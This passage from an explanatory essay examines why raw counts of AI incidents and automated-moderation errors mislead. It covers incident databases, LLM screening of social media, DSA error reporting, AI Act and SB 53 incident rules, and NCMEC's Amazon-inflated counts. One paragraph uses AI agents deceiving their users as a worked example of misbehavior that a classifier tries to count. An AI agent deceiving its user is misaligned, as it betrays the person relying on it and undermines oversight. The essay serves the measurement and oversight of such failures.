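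Incidents in a database also vary greatly in scale. One entry may describe a single false answer from a chatbot, while another describes a benefits system that wronged thousands of people, but a count gives both the same weight.

The maintainers don't present their incident collections as measures of prevalence. The OECD cautions that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. The AI Incident Database aims to help developers learn from past failures, as accident records do in aviation. A list of cases can serve that purpose without being complete. Aviation authorities can also calculate accident rates because they know how many flights take off, but the same can't be done for AI because no public record shows how many tasks AI systems carry out.

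Researchers can also use an LLM to search social media for posts about AI misbehavior. This can find cases that journalists miss, but people don't post about every case, and the LLM misclassifies some posts. Suppose it reads ten million posts about AI agents, and 500 of them describe an agent that deceived its user. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, it flags 400 of those 500 posts and about 1,000 others. If people then write twice as many posts about agents but still only 500 describe deception, the number of flagged posts rises from about 1,400 to about 2,400.

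Researchers can remove most false positives by reading the flagged posts. But several posts may describe the same event, and a screenshot rarely shows what the user asked the agent to do beforehand. Merging duplicates and checking the evidence gives researchers a minimum number of cases that became public. They can't turn that number into a rate without knowing how many agents were at work and how often users notice deception and post about it.

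### What the law asks companies to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the missing information. Article 15 requires online services, except small ones, to publish a content moderation report at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must also break these indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal a classifier that works well in English but badly in Maltese.

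The Act doesn't specify which error rate to publish. A platform could give the share of its removals that were wrong, its false positive rate or its miss rate. Several large platforms have used the share of automated removals that they reversed after an appeal. That share is easy to count, but it can be far lower than the share of removals that were wrong. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If users successfully appeal 20,000 of the wrongful removals, the platform will report an error rate of 2%, although the true rate is 10%. Making appeals harder would lower the reported rate further. The reported rate also doesn't count posts that the classifier missed.

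Laws on AI incidents require even less. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the authorities. California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. Developers must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved their internal use of a model. Neither law requires developers to report how much of their traffic they monitor or what share of incidents their monitoring finds.

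These laws are designed to let authorities respond to individual events, and a developer shouldn't delay an urgent report to calculate its monitor's recall. But leaving recall out matters when someone adds up the reports. California's emergency office is due to publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027. If the number of reported incidents rises from 4 to 12, readers will need to know whether more developers reported, whether developers monitored more of their systems, or whether models caused more harm.

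### The case for publishing raw counts

NCMEC was right to publish the count of 485,000. A raw count is the right measure of workload, because staff have to handle false reports as well as true ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* describes how reports from TikTok and Discord that had nothing to do with child exploitation disrupted the work of NCMEC's staff. The government needs to know about those reports too when it decides how much money NCMEC needs.

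Raw counts can also give an early warning. NCMEC released its half-year figures in September 2025 so that the public wouldn't have to wait until the end of the year. The jump in reports was the first public sign that something unusual had happened at Amazon. A careful estimate of prevalence would have taken much longer, and might have hidden the jump by discarding Amazon's reports as an outlier.

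Publication also lets outsiders check the figures. The New York Times story gave a separate number for each company, and Pfefferkorn became suspicious because Amazon's was five times OpenAI's. Bloomberg's reporters then asked Amazon about it. If NCMEC had published only a total, or a total adjusted by an undisclosed method, the mistake might have lasted much longer than six months.

This defense is convincing only if the publisher says clearly what it counted. In July 2025, NCMEC could have said that 485,000 reports carried a generative AI mark, that 380,000 of them came from a single Amazon account and included no files, and that it didn't know how many involved AI-generated images. It had this information, and the explanation would have been short enough for one paragraph of a news story.

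A company or agency that regularly publishes such counts should state the unit (reports, files, incidents or people) and the definition, and give separate figures for the largest sources. It should state how many items people reviewed before the count, how they chose those items, and how many they confirmed. It should also give the amount of material searched and the date of any change in the law, the form, the classifier or its threshold, since each can make the count jump. If a source later withdraws items, the publisher should revise the old total. For example, NCMEC's figure of 1.5 million for 2025 includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon, which has withdrawn nearly all of them.
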